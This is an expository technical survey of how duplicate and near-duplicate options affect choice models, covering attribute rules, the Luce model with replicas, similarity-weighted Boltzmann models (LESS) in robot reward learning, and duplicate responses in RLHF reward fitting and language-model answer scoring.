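Strong richness requires enough variety among the options to meet two conditions. First, for any set A, any other set C and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there must be rival options outside C against which people choose from A with exactly that probability. Second, every set must have a "fine" duplicate made of new options. In an attribute rule, a set is fine if each of its options has only one attribute, so the set of S and T is fine but R is not.

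By Theorem 2, a choice rule with strong richness satisfies weak independence and elimination of duplicates if and only if it is a complete attribute rule. An attribute rule is complete if every attribute has at least two archetypes, which are options that have only that attribute, with intensity 1.

The proof shows where the numbers in the formula come from:

1. Take the options that can't be split further, and keep one from each group of duplicates. The ones that remain don't overlap, so weak independence amounts to full independence among them.
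2. By Theorem 1, choices among these options follow a Luce rule. Its values become the attribute values w.
3. Replace every other option with a fine duplicate. R, for instance, becomes one airline to the first destination and one to the second.
4. Count how many of each kind the replacement contains. These counts are the intensities, which is why they are whole numbers.

Strong richness also makes the result unique except for the overall scale of the attribute values and the scale of the intensities within each attribute. The choices therefore determine which attributes the chooser responds to, but not the names of those attributes.

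A Luce chooser with a wide range of options doesn't satisfy strong richness, because every set of options overlaps with every other. So that Theorem 2 covers the Luce rule, Gul and colleagues add copies of every option that differ only in a feature the chooser ignores, such as colour.

### Attribute rules and random utility

Theorem 3 compares the attribute rule with random utility models when the number of options is finite. Every Luce rule is an attribute rule, and every attribute rule is a random utility model. Attribute rules can also approximate any random utility model as closely as we like.

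An attribute rule is a random utility model because its choices can be described as drawing one random ranking of all the options and picking the highest-ranked option on any menu. To form this ranking, the person first draws a random ranking of the attributes according to a Luce rule. The person then ranks each option by the highest-ranked attribute it has, and uses a second random draw to break ties.

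To approximate a random utility model with an attribute rule, we can treat the model as a population in which each type of person has a fixed ranking. Each type becomes an attribute whose value is its share of the population. Every option has every attribute, with intensities so uneven that each type nearly always chooses the option it ranks higher. The formula is then the same as for the latent class model. The match is only approximate because every option has some attribute and so always has some chance of being chosen. A commuter who drives every day, for example, fits a random utility model but no attribute rule.

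This makes the attribute rule flexible enough to fit data that elimination by aspects can't, such as the shares for the three gambles that Mellers and colleagues studied. For three options, a random utility model can match any pairwise shares as long as the shares for A over B, B over C and C over A add up to between 100 and 200 per cent. Here they are 59, 72 and 49 per cent, which add up to 180, so some attribute rule comes arbitrarily close to them. Because of this flexibility, a good fit from an unrestricted attribute rule on a finite set of options supports random utility in general, not the two-step process in particular.

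Attribute rules also satisfy regularity, so they can't produce the attraction effect. Gul and colleagues suggest allowing attributes with negative values. If a decoy shared an unattractive attribute, such as a high price, with an existing option, that attribute would then do less to lower the existing option's chance of being chosen.

That explanation is incomplete. If the decoy has only attributes that the existing option also has, the rivals keep the same probabilities, so any choices the decoy gets must come from the option it was supposed to help. The decoy must also share an attractive attribute with a rival. Suppose a light laptop has low weight, worth 2, and a small display, worth −1, and a heavy laptop has a low price, worth 2. The light one gets a third of the choices. Now add a decoy that has the small display at the same intensity as the light laptop and the low price at half the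 intensity of the heavy one. The light laptop's share rises to 50 per cent, the heavy one's falls to 44 per cent and the decoy gets 6 per cent.

### Differences from elimination by aspects and cross-nested logit

Someone who eliminates by aspects keeps removing options until one is left, while someone following the attribute rule picks a single attribute and then chooses among the options that have it. In the airline example, if the aspects are the two destinations, a traveller who eliminates by aspects and picks the first destination keeps R and S. The only remaining difference between them is that R also flies to the second destination, so the traveller always chooses R, despite not going there.

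Elimination by aspects requires R's share on the full menu to be at least the product of its shares against S and against T, which is 9/16. The actual share is 1/2, so no choice of aspects lets the model closely approximate the airline example. Conversely, an attribute rule can approximate every case of elimination by aspects, by Theorem 3, because each case is a random utility model.

Cross-nested logit resembles the attribute rule more closely, since it also has overlapping groups and can be written as two Luce choices for any one menu. But the weight of a nest depends on the options in it. If β is 1, λ is 0.5 and each bus has a V of 0, the bus nest has a weight of 1 with one bus and 1.41 with two, while the value of the bus attribute would be the same in both cases. Gul and colleagues regard this constancy as the feature of Luce's model that the attribute rule preserves. They also point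 out that their model derives the attributes from choices, whereas users of cross-nested logit must specify the nests. This advantage holds in full only under strong richness.

### Choices that lead to further choices

Duplicates also arise when people decide in stages, because different first steps can lead to the same outcome. Suppose a commuter likes cycling, the bus, the tram and the train equally. At the front door the commuter can get on the bicycle, walk to a stop that has buses and trams, or walk to a station that has buses, trams and trains. Everything available at the stop is also available at the station.

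Gul and colleagues extend the attribute rule to such decision trees by treating the possible outcomes as the attributes of each step. The intensity of a step for an outcome is the sum of the intensities of everything the step leads to. They add one axiom, consistency, under which a menu and a single step leading to that menu are duplicates. Postponing part of a decision then has no effect on options outside that part. Their Theorem 4 shows that, if strong richness holds, the rule has this additive form exactly when it satisfies consistency and the two earlier axioms.

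The commuter picks each of the four outcomes with probability 1/4. The bicycle can be reached only by cycling, and the train only through the station. The bus and the tram can each be reached through either the stop or the station, so their probability is split evenly between the two. The commuter's first step is therefore cycling with probability 1/4, the stop with probability 1/4 and the station with probability 1/2. If every outcome has reward 0 and β is 1, the soft Bellman equation would instead give these steps weights of 1, 2 and 3. The probability of cycling would then be only 1/6, because the equation counts the bus and the tram twice.

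Gul and colleagues assume that at the second stage the commuter chooses as if the earlier step had never happened. The final outcomes are then:

| Outcome | All four on one menu | In two stages |
|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 25% | 25% |
| Bus | 25% | 29% |
| Tram | 25% | 29% |
| Train | 25% | 17% |

The second way of reaching the bus and the tram does not lower the probability of choosing the bicycle, but it does lower the probability of choosing the train. If every outcome appeared only once in the tree, an attribute rule that extends a Luce rule would give the same final probabilities however the analyst arranged the stages.

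Extra chances to choose something can even make it less likely to be chosen. Suppose a passenger likes coffee and tea equally and can buy one drink at any of three stations. Coffee's share is then 50 per cent. If the last station stops selling coffee, that share rises to 54 per cent, because a passenger who thinks of coffee at the first station now buys it there with probability 1/2 instead of 1/3, and so has fewer occasions to switch to tea. Whether real people behave this way is unclear, as Gul and colleagues note that there is little experimental work on random choice in stages. Robotics researchers have since adapted the attribute rule to the related problem of many similar trajectories.

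### The Luce model with replicas

Much of the attribute rule's machinery is unnecessary if the only problem is exact copies. Faro (2023), in *The Luce model with replicas*, gives axioms for a simpler rule that avoids the red-bus problem. As Sudano (2024), in *Categorize and randomize*, describes it, the options fall into separate classes and the members of a class are equally likely to be chosen. In formula form:

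P(x from M) = (value of x's class / total value of the classes on M) × (1 / number of members of x's class on M)

This is the attribute rule with one attribute per option and every intensity equal to 1. It gives the same answers for the train and the three buses, and it turns McFadden's advice to list only distinct options into a choice rule. Once the classes are known, the analyst estimates two free values for ten options in three classes.

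The simpler rule can't represent the airlines, or a tram that is only partly like a bus. Faro shows that the rule satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, which many of the pairwise experiments contradict. On menus of two options it always agrees with some Luce rule, so pairwise choices can't reveal which options are replicas.

Sudano keeps the classes but allows any pattern of choice inside them, including decoy effects. A group of options counts as a category if it meets two conditions, which an observer can check on ordinary menus. The odds between two members must not depend on which options outside the group are available. Once one member is on the menu, adding other members must not change the probability of choosing any option outside the group. If city cars form a category, a new one may help one existing city car against another, but it can't take buyers from a large SUV.

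The second condition concerns what happens when an option is added, so it rules out the car and the bicycle that a Luce chooser merely likes equally. It also rules out every pair of airlines. S and T, for example, aren't a category, because R's share falls from 3/4 to 1/2 when T is added to R and S. The airlines therefore have no structure in Sudano's model, whereas two of them duplicate the third under the definition that Gul and colleagues use.

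### What richness asks of real data

No real dataset satisfies strong richness, which implies infinitely many attributes and infinitely many archetypes for each one. Theorem 2 also assumes we know the choice probabilities on every finite menu, but *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* observes that datasets usually don't even include every pair of options.

Testing even one pair of options takes a lot of data. With ten options, checking whether the red bus duplicates the blue one means comparing two menus for each non-empty set of the other eight, which makes 255 comparisons and 510 menus. Measuring the difference between two menus to within five percentage points takes about 770 people per menu if the share is close to one half. Testing every menu this precisely would take roughly 390,000 choices, and would show only that the buses are approximately duplicates. In practice, a researcher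 would test a few menus and assume the result holds for the rest.

Researchers can add some variety artificially. Gul and colleagues show that offering lotteries over a handful of options can supply the weaker richness that Theorem 1 needs, provided the value of a lottery is the average of the values of its prizes. Decision trees supply duplicates easily, because the consistency axiom makes a step that leads only to the bus a duplicate of the bus. Gul and colleagues prove that a Luce rule with enough variety extends to trees in exactly one way, and that the extension always has strong richness. But the axiom fails for a commuter who dislikes the extra step and so doesn't treat the two as the same.

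Without richness, different sets of attributes can fit the same choices perfectly. The commuters described earlier choose evenly between any two of the car, the bus and the tram, but drive only 42 per cent of the time when all three are available. One explanation is that the car has an attribute worth 1, the bus and the tram share an attribute worth 0.62, and each of them has a further attribute worth 0.38. Another is that the car has an attribute worth 1, the bus and the tram share an attribute worth 1 and have none of their own, and all three options share an attribute worth 1.85. A commuter who picks that last attribute chooses among the three options at random.

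Both explanations give the same probabilities on every menu of the three options. But if the city adds a second, identical tram line, the share of commuters who drive stays at 42 per cent under the first explanation and falls to 38 per cent under the second.

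## Similarity-reweighted Boltzmann models in robotics

We often can't tell from choices alone which attributes a person responds to, as the two explanations of the tram showed. Robot designers usually guess, by listing the features they expect people to care about, such as how close a cup passes to a laptop or how fast an arm moves. Each trajectory is then described by a short list of numbers, its feature vector, and the reward is often a weighted sum of those numbers. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee et al., 2020) uses feature vectors in place of the attributes in the attribute rule. Its model, LESS ("Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"), is a Boltzmann model that gives less weight to trajectories with many similar alternatives.

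### Why trajectories come in near-copies

A trajectory specifies a position at every moment of a motion, so small variations at each moment combine into many trajectories. Suppose a planner describes a walk around one side of a table by ten waypoints, and each waypoint can stay in place or shift a centimetre to either side. This gives 3^10, or 59,049, trajectories that an observer would call the same walk. If a narrow gap on the other side of the table allows only one trajectory, the Boltzmann model with equal rewards gives that trajectory a probability of 1 in 59,050. With β = 1, it would need about 11 units of extra reward to be as likely as all the others together.

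Real motion is continuous, so the sum in the denominator becomes an integral over all possible trajectories, as *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions* (2023) describes. An integral needs a measure of volume, which depends on the coordinates the designer uses to describe the motion. The same small turn of a robot's shoulder moves its hand further when the arm is stretched out, so a region of trajectories that is small in joint angles can be large in hand positions. The choice of coordinates therefore changes the model's predictions.

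*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the usual form of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a common way to learn rewards from demonstrations. The method applies the Boltzmann model to all trajectories from the starting point and adjusts the reward weights until the model's average features equal those of the demonstrations.

Duplicate paths distort the model's average feature value. Suppose the only feature is +1 for a path to the left of an obstacle and −1 for a path to the right, and the planner lists one left path and three right ones. People go left half the time, so their average is 0. With a weight of 0, the model predicts left a quarter of the time, and its average is −0.5. The method therefore raises the weight to 0.55, where the averages match, which wrongly implies that people prefer the left.

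Jeon and colleagues list several ways to approximate the denominator. One of them, importance sampling, draws a sample of trajectories and divides each one's term by the chance of drawing it, so a region doesn't count for more just because the planner sampled it heavily. This doesn't solve the problem of duplicate options, because the integral it estimates still gives a wide space more weight than a narrow gap.

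### Counting similar trajectories

Write φ(ξ) for the feature vector of a trajectory ξ, and let β be 1. LESS starts from an attribute rule in which each distinct feature vector φ on the menu is an attribute worth exp(R(φ)). This rule has the same form as the Luce model with replicas, so trajectories with identical features share one weight equally. In a continuous space, however, hardly any two trajectories have exactly the same features. Almost every trajectory then keeps a weight to itself, and the rule turns back into the Boltzmann model. Bobu and colleagues therefore divided each trajectory's weight by a sum of similarities instead of by the number of exact copies:

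P(ξ from M) is proportional to exp(R(φ(ξ))) / (sum of s(φ(ξ), φ(ξ')) over every trajectory ξ' on M)

The function s is 1 when two feature vectors are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The sum includes ξ itself, so a trajectory unlike any other on the menu has a count of 1. In a continuous space, an integral replaces the sum.

Take one left path and three right paths with equal rewards, and let the left path have nothing in common with the others:

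| Similarity between any two right paths | Count for each right path | P(left) | P(each right path) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The last row is the Boltzmann prediction. LESS works much like path-size logit, with distance between features in place of shared streets, and it has a similar weakness: its count of similar trajectories ignores how good they are. Suppose there is one left path and one right path of equal reward, so each has a probability of one half. The designer then adds a variant of the right path that nobody would take, with a similarity of 0.9 to the original. The right path's count rises to 1.9, and the left path's probability rises to 0.66. Adding an option has raised the probability of an existing one, which violates regularity. A robot planner that generates many poor variants of one route will therefore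 shift the model's predictions away from that route.

### LESS as a choice of base measure

LESS divides each trajectory's Boltzmann weight by the local density D, which is the same as subtracting ln D from its reward. On a fixed menu, it is therefore a Boltzmann model with adjusted rewards. Three identical right paths, for example, each have a density of 3 and lose ln 3, or about 1.10, units of reward. Independence of irrelevant alternatives fails only when the menu changes, because a new trajectory raises the density around its neighbours but not elsewhere.

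Both models are cases of a more general form:

P(ξ) is proportional to q(ξ) · exp(R(ξ))

The function q is the base measure, or reference distribution. It determines the choice probabilities of a person whose reward is zero everywhere and who therefore has no preferences among the trajectories. The ordinary Boltzmann model sets q to 1, so this person chooses uniformly among the trajectories the designer listed. LESS sets q to 1/D, so the person's choices are spread roughly evenly over the feature vectors that the menu covers.

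Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived the general form by choosing, among all distributions that match the average features of the demonstrations, the one closest to q in Kullback–Leibler divergence. In a world with random events, maximum entropy learning takes q to be the probability of those events. Relative entropy inverse reinforcement learning is otherwise identical, but it multiplies that probability by the probability that a baseline policy would produce the trajectory.

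A baseline can correct for duplicate paths without measuring similarity. Suppose the left path splits from the three right paths at a fork, and the right paths separate from each other a little further on. A random-walk baseline, which picks a direction at random at each junction, gives the left path probability 1/2 and each right path 1/6, as LESS does when the right paths are identical. If all four paths separate at the starting point, the same baseline gives each 1/4. It therefore treats paths as copies when they separate late, which may not be how the walker sees them.

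Pitis points out that choosing in proportion to a reference policy times exp(βQ), where Q is the long-run value of an action, is still a Luce rule, because the reference probability can be absorbed into the option's value. If each option's reference probability stays the same when the menu changes, so do the odds between any two options, and the red-bus problem remains. *MEReQ* (2024), a method for learning from a person's interventions in a robot's actions, includes a prior probability for each trajectory in its formula. A fixed prior of this kind can discount duplicates that the designer knew about in advance, but it won't adjust when the planner adds more copies.

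LESS also depends on the choice of coordinates, because it measures density in feature space. Suppose four paths pass an obstacle at distances of 10, 20, 40 and 80 centimetres. In centimetres, the first two are close together and the last is far from the others, so LESS favours the 80-centimetre path. If the designer uses the logarithm of distance instead, the four are evenly spaced and the last path loses its advantage over the first. The designer can often compensate for this kind of change in a reward function by adjusting its weights, but not in the similarity count.

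Features missing from the designer's list cause a different error. Stanford's lecture slides *Reward Models* teach LESS as the answer to duplicates in trajectory spaces. They list as an advantage that trajectories with the same feature vector don't add weight, for example when a robot's sensors can't detect the difference between two paths. That is an advantage only if the person doesn't notice the difference either. Suppose the three right paths pass over carpet, tile and grass, which matter to the walker, but the designer's features record only the side of the obstacle. If the walker picks evenly among the four paths, the left one gets 25 per cent of the choices. LESS predicts 50 per cent for a walker with no preference, so it wrongly infers that this walker prefers the right side. The Boltzmann model is correct here, because each path is a separate option.

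### Choosing the bandwidth

The designer also has to decide how quickly similarity falls with distance. A common choice for s is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/(2σ²)), where d is the distance between two feature vectors and σ is the bandwidth. Suppose there is one feature, the left path has the value 0, and the right paths have the values 9, 10 and 11. With equal rewards, LESS gives the left path these probabilities:

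| Bandwidth σ | P(left) |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 0.25 |

LESS reproduces the Boltzmann model when the bandwidth is very small or very large. With a very small bandwidth, each trajectory's count includes only itself, and with a very large one it includes every trajectory in full, so the counts are equal in both cases. LESS changes the predictions only when the bandwidth is larger than the gaps within a group and smaller than the gaps between groups.

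*LESS is More* gives a rule for choosing the bandwidth σ from the trajectories by maximum likelihood, as statisticians do when they estimate densities. The rule picks the bandwidth that makes the estimated density at the trajectories highest. As printed, the rule is flawed because the density at each trajectory includes that trajectory's similarity to itself. Each trajectory sits at the peak of its own Gaussian kernel, and that peak gets taller as σ shrinks because the area under the kernel must stay 1. The score therefore seems to grow without limit as σ goes to 0. In the example, once σ is 0.1 or smaller, dividing it by ten multiplies the likelihood of the four trajectories by 10,000.

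The usual remedy is to leave each trajectory out when estimating the density at its own position. In the example, this gives a best bandwidth of just under 6 and a probability of 0.39 for the left path. The paper's experiments must have used a bandwidth above zero, because LESS and the Boltzmann model gave different results, and at zero they would have agreed. But anyone who follows the printed formula literally may end up with the Boltzmann model without noticing.

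### A test with one left path and three right ones

Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people to choose between paths, and excluded 3 of them. The control group of 40 had one path on the left and one on the right, and 47.5 per cent chose the left path. The other 37 people had the same left path and three similar paths on the right, and 41 per cent chose the left path.

Each model uses the control group's choices to predict the share of people who choose the left path when there are three right paths. In the control group, 47.5 per cent chose left and 52.5 per cent chose right, which gives odds of 0.90 to 1. The Boltzmann model keeps those odds between the left path and each of the three right paths, so it predicts that 0.90/3.90, or 23 per cent, will choose left. LESS treats the three right paths as copies and still predicts 47.5 per cent.

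Of the 37 people, 15 went left. The Boltzmann model predicted between 8 and 9, and LESS predicted between 17 and 18, so the result is closer to LESS's prediction. The degree of substitution is about 0.7.

The sample is too small to support firm conclusions. If the Boltzmann prediction of 23 per cent were exact, the observed share would be about 2.5 standard errors above it, which is fairly strong evidence against the model. But that prediction comes from a control group of only 40 people, and allowing for noise in both groups reduces the gap to about 1.8 standard errors. The data also fit partial substitution at least as well as the full substitution that LESS assumed. A similarity of about 0.63 between the right paths would have reproduced the observed 41 per cent. An experiment that varied the distance between the right paths could measure how similarity falls with distance, which this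 single comparison cannot do.

People in this study chose from a short list. Someone guiding a robot arm to show it a task has no such list, and may plan in terms of "go round the left side" without considering individual trajectories. Duplicates would then probably matter even less than they did in the study, but this is a guess.

### What a robot infers with each model

*LESS is More* claims that the Boltzmann model learns too much from demonstrations in sparse regions of feature space and too little from those in crowded regions, just as the Luce observer in the car and bus example learned too much from a drive and too little from a bus ride.

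The claim holds when there are only two kinds of path, but not always when there are three. Suppose a person can take a lone path on the left, a lone path on the right, or any of ten identical paths through the middle. The observer considers two hypotheses about what the paths are worth, and sees the person go left:

| | Left path | Right path | Each middle path | P(left), Boltzmann | P(left), LESS |
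|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis A | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0.088 | 0.43 |
| Hypothesis B | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.071 | 0.20 |

The choice favours hypothesis A by 2.1 to 1 under LESS but by only 1.2 to 1 under the Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann model learns too little from the left path even though that path is in a sparse region. Hypothesis A also makes the crowded middle attractive, so the ten copies take most of the probability that A would otherwise have given to the left path. Designers therefore can't assume that a Boltzmann robot always errs in the same direction on unusual demonstrations.

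Bobu and colleagues tested inference in simulation. The simulated people chose their demonstrations by either LESS or the Boltzmann model, and the observer used either model to interpret them. They measured how much probability the observer ended up giving to the true reward. Whichever model the simulated people followed, the observer did significantly better by using the same one. An observer with the right model of the person should do better, so the simulation shows how much a wrong model harms inference, but not which model is right about people. A designer who adopts LESS as a precaution could therefore make inference worse if people actually follow the Boltzmann model.

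The last experiment used real demonstrations. Twelve people taught a robot arm with seven joints three tasks that involved carrying a coffee cup in relation to another object, such as a laptop. The features included the arm's speed and the cup's distance from the object. A real person's true reward is unknown, so the researchers couldn't score accuracy. Instead, they drew ten sets of sampled trajectories to stand for the menu, ran the inference with each set, and measured the disagreement among the ten resulting beliefs by their Kullback–Leibler divergence from one another. The sets ranged in size from 10 to 1,000 trajectories.

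LESS gave steadier beliefs than the Boltzmann model when the robot learned from one demonstration at a time and had small sets, but the Boltzmann model was steadier when the researchers pooled the demonstrations for a single inference.

The first result is expected if the Boltzmann model is sensitive to where the sampled trajectories cluster. The second is harder to explain. In both models, the set of trajectories affects the inference only through the denominator. Pooling N demonstrations raises that denominator to the power N, which amplifies any sampling error in both models and doesn't obviously favour either. The measure itself may be part of the explanation, since ten narrow beliefs centred on slightly different values diverge more than ten broad ones.

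Consistency across the ten sets of demonstrations is also limited evidence, because a robot that ignored every demonstration would hold the same belief for all ten and get a perfect score. The arm study is therefore evidence that LESS is more robust to sampling variation when data are scarce, but not that it recovers what people want.

### Corrections as choices among nearby trajectories

People often teach a robot by pushing it. Jeon and colleagues treat each possible push as choosing a smoothly bent version of the robot's planned motion. The start and end stay fixed, and the shape of the bend depends on a rule the designer picks. One common rule penalises differences between the changes at neighbouring moments. Under this rule, a push that raises the arm by 6 centimetres halfway through the motion also raises it by 3 centimetres at the quarter points.

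Every option on this menu is a slightly bent version of the same plan, so almost all of them are near-copies of others. The number in each direction depends on how much space the arm has. Suppose the arm moves just above a table, with space for ten distinguishable pushes upwards and only one downwards, and the person thinks only in terms of "higher" and "lower". The numbers are then the same as in the example with one car and ten buses, so the Boltzmann model learns too much from the downward push and too little from each upward one.

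An alternative reading avoids the problem by reducing the menu to two options, the robot's original trajectory and the improved one. Jeon and colleagues note that this is in effect a comparison. The robot then learns nothing from the pushes that the person could have given but didn't. If someone raises the arm by 3 centimetres when 10 were possible, the robot learns only that 3 is better than 0.

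*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) describes a method that deliberately generates near-copies of a person's trajectory by adding smooth random noise to it, then trains a reward model to score the original above the copies. Each comparison has only two terms in its denominator, so the copies can't accumulate there. They can still make the robot overconfident if it treats the comparisons as independent evidence. If each comparison favours one hypothesis by 1.1 to 1, a hundred of them together favour it by about 14,000 to 1, although all hundred come from a single demonstration and the alternatives hardly differ.

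People also can't choose between near-identical pushes with any precision. In a simulation in *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), a person wants a robot to carry a cup closer to the table, but their noisy pushes also tend to move the cup closer to their body. A robot that updates its estimates for all features at once wrongly infers at first that the person cares about the cup's distance from their body, and the person has to spend effort correcting it. A robot that updates only one feature at each step makes fewer unintended inferences and converges faster. This advantage disappears when the simulated person pushes perfectly.

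LESS would not prevent the mistake. A push straight down and a push down and slightly inwards have different feature vectors, so a small bandwidth makes them separate options, although they were the same push to the person. The relevant similarity comes from what the person's hand can control, and a designer would need to measure it separately from the features in the reward.

### Menus the person never had

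A designer's list of options can also include trajectories that the person could not have produced. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, consider someone who uses a joystick to teach an assistive robot arm to carry coffee upright. The joystick is so hard to use that the person's best attempt spills three-quarters of the cup. If the robot assumes the person could have shown any trajectory, it infers that they wanted to spill the coffee, because many other trajectories would have spilled less.

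Jonnavittula and Losey argue that a designer who must get the menu wrong should make it too small. Their analysis assumes a person who always picks the best available trajectory:

- If the robot's menu is too large, it becomes at least as confident as a robot that knows the true menu, and in the worst case it becomes certain of the wrong reward.
- If the menu is too small, the robot is at most as confident as it should be, and in the worst case it learns nothing.

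The proofs also assume that no two trajectories have the same reward, which rules out exact copies. The first result can fail when the chooser is noisy and the menu contains copies. If the observer's menu wrongly lists ten buses when only one runs, a bus ride moves their confidence to 0.56 when it should be 0.75.

Correcting for copies can even make a wrong menu more harmful. Suppose the person can produce only three nearly identical tilted trajectories, and the robot's menu also includes an upright one that the joystick can't achieve. The robot considers two hypotheses, that an upright trajectory is worth 3 and a tilted one 1, or the reverse. It then sees a tilted demonstration, which in truth is no evidence at all, because the person had nothing else to offer:

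| Model | Evidence for "wants the cup tilted" |
|---|---|
| Correct menu, either model | 1 to 1 |
| Wrong menu, Boltzmann | 1.8 to 1 |
| Wrong menu, LESS with similarity 1 | 3 to 1 |

In the Boltzmann model, the three copies reduce the probability of the upright trajectory, which is impossible for the person. LESS removes this effect, so the robot infers more from the person's failure to choose that trajectory. A designer should therefore determine which options are available to the person before deciding how much to discount similar ones.

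People teaching a task rarely demonstrate their worst options, so waiting for a person to show everything they can do may not reveal the full menu. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if a person can either tilt the cup or flip it over completely, and β is 5, the chance of seeing a flip in 50 demonstrations is at most 29 per cent.

Their method therefore builds a small menu from the demonstrations by adding trajectories that the person could plausibly have produced with less care: versions with small random errors, versions with fewer joystick commands, and versions whose commands change less often. The attempt that spilled three-quarters of the coffee now looks good beside alternatives that spill more, so the robot infers that the person wanted the cup upright.

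They tested this with ten students who used a two-axis joystick to control an arm with seven joints. The students had to drop rubbish in a bin behind an obstacle while controlling only the position of the robot's hand, stack a marker while the robot's motion was noisy, and carry coffee on an arm whose sideways movement tilted the cup. Each gave three to five demonstrations per task. The new method estimated the intended reward more accurately than either a method that assumed every trajectory was possible or one that compared the demonstrations only with noisy versions of themselves. The students rated it significantly higher than both.

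The tasks were designed so that users could not do what they wanted, which favours a method that assumes they can't. The robot learns less from each demonstration by a skilled user, because it considers fewer options than the user had. Jonnavittula and Losey also acknowledge that the ways of generating alternatives need tuning, perhaps separately for each environment.

All the added trajectories are similar to the demonstration, so the method creates the kind of menu on which LESS and the Boltzmann model differ. If it generates fifty noisy versions and five simpler ones, most of the terms in the Boltzmann denominator come from the noisy versions. The students' results suggest that the simpler versions provided most of the useful information, since noisy versions alone did worse. Weighting by similarity might make that information clearer.

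### Why the plain formula persists

*LESS is More* won the best paper award at the 2020 ACM/IEEE conference on human–robot interaction, according to *Robot Models of Human Behavior*, the project web page by Bobu, Scobee and colleagues. Much later work on reward inference still uses a formula with no term for similarity. The maximum entropy models in *Principles of Robot Autonomy* and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference*, both from 2026, have the plain exponential form.

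*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that it helps to fit the Boltzmann model's β separately, and warns against treating all human behaviour as noisily rational in this sense. But no value of β corrects for copies when the options are equally good, as in the red-bus example.

Computation may partly explain the slow uptake. The number of trajectories grows exponentially with their length, but Snoswell and colleagues can still sum over them exactly when the world has a manageable number of distinct states. Their algorithm moves through the states step by step and carries forward a partial sum for each one. This works because both the reward and their base measure split into a factor for each step. The density in LESS doesn't split, because it compares the features of each whole trajectory with those of every other. A designer who uses LESS therefore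 has to work with a sample, and computing the similarity counts for 1,000 sampled trajectories takes about half a million pairwise comparisons. That is quick on a modern computer, but sampling brings back the dependence on the sample that LESS was meant to reduce.

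## Duplicate text responses in reward learning and in language-model choices

Near-copies are even more common in text than in motion, because a writer can reword almost any sentence without changing its meaning. Pitis gives an example with ten paraphrases and one distinct answer, all equally good. The Boltzmann model assigns the paraphrases a combined probability of 91 per cent.

In practice, developers usually penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, which multiplies each exponential term in the plain formula by the reference model's probability for that response. If all eleven rewards are equal, the trained model keeps the reference model's probabilities. If those were 50 per cent for the distinct answer and 5 per cent for each of the ten paraphrases, the split between the distinct answer and the paraphrases as a group stays even. Copies therefore do harm only if they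 distort the reference model's probabilities or the rewards. They can affect how we interpret those probabilities and how we learn the rewards.

### One answer in many wordings

A language model assigns probabilities to strings of text rather than to ideas. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *Surface Form Competition* that this can lower the score of a correct answer in multiple-choice tests, where a common method is to pick the listed answer with the highest probability. "Computer" and "PC" may both be correct, but if only "computer" is listed, the probability assigned to "PC" does not count toward it.

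Suppose a model assigns probability 0.20 to "computer", 0.25 to "PC" and 0.30 to "telephone", and the test lists only "computer" and "telephone". The method picks "telephone", although "computer" and "PC" have a combined probability of 0.45. This is the same mistake the observer made with the car and the two buses.

Holtzman and colleagues propose dividing each answer's probability by the probability it has in that kind of task without the question. Suppose "computer" has a probability of 0.04 without the question and 0.20 with it, and "telephone" has 0.10 and 0.30. Dividing gives 5 for "computer" and 3 for "telephone", so the right answer scores higher. The division removes the effect of synonyms exactly if "computer" takes the same fraction of its family's probability with and without the question. It also changes what the score measures, since an answer can now score highest because it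 was improbable without the question.

Competition of this kind sometimes can't change the result. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) compares the total probability of all unlisted strings with the gap between the top two listed answers. If the top two have 0.55 and 0.35 and unlisted strings have 0.10, the first answer would still lead if every unlisted string were a synonym of the second. In the computer example, the gap is 0.10 and unlisted strings have 0.50, so the first answer might not keep its lead.

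### Copies among pairwise comparisons

The rewards often come from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People choose the better of two responses to a prompt, a Bradley–Terry model converts their choices into one score per response, and developers train the language model to write responses that score highly. Duplicate responses cause problems when the Bradley–Terry model is fitted, because a single score has to account for a response's results against all its opponents. This differs from the red-bus problem, in which a duplicate takes a share of the choices as a third option.

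The best-fitting scores make each response's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, so if people compare every pair equally often, a response with more wins has a higher score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) prove this in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* and show that the resulting ranking is the same as the Borda count's, the points-based voting method that violated Arrow's condition in the earlier example.

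Suppose A beats B 60 per cent of the time, B beats C 80 per cent and C beats A 55 per cent. The table shows each response's expected wins from one comparison with every other response, first when there is one B and then when there are three identical copies of B, which beat each other half the time.

| Response | Wins with one B | Wins with three copies of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 + 0.45 = 1.05 | 3 × 0.60 + 0.45 = 2.25 |
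| Each B | 0.40 + 0.80 = 1.20 | 0.40 + 0.80 + 2 × 0.50 = 2.20 |
| C | 0.55 + 0.20 = 0.75 | 0.55 + 3 × 0.20 = 1.15 |

B ranks first when it appears once, but A overtakes it when B appears three times. The two extra copies give A two more opponents that it usually beats, while each copy of B gets two more opponents that it only ties with. People's preferences are the same in both cases, and A beats B 60 per cent of the time, but the fitted model predicts 45 per cent with one copy of B and 51 per cent with three.

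The change in the scores is small, but training can magnify it. B scores 0.20 above A before the copies of B are added and 0.04 below A afterwards. If the reference model gives the two responses equal probability and training multiplies rewards by 20, the trained model favours B over A by 60 to 1 without the copies. With the copies, it favours A over each copy of B by 2.3 to 1.

Copies do no harm if people's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model, because one set of scores then matches every pairwise probability, whichever opponents we add. In the example, no set of scores can do this because the majority choices form a cycle. The fitted scores are therefore a compromise between the comparisons, and adding copies changes which comparisons count most.

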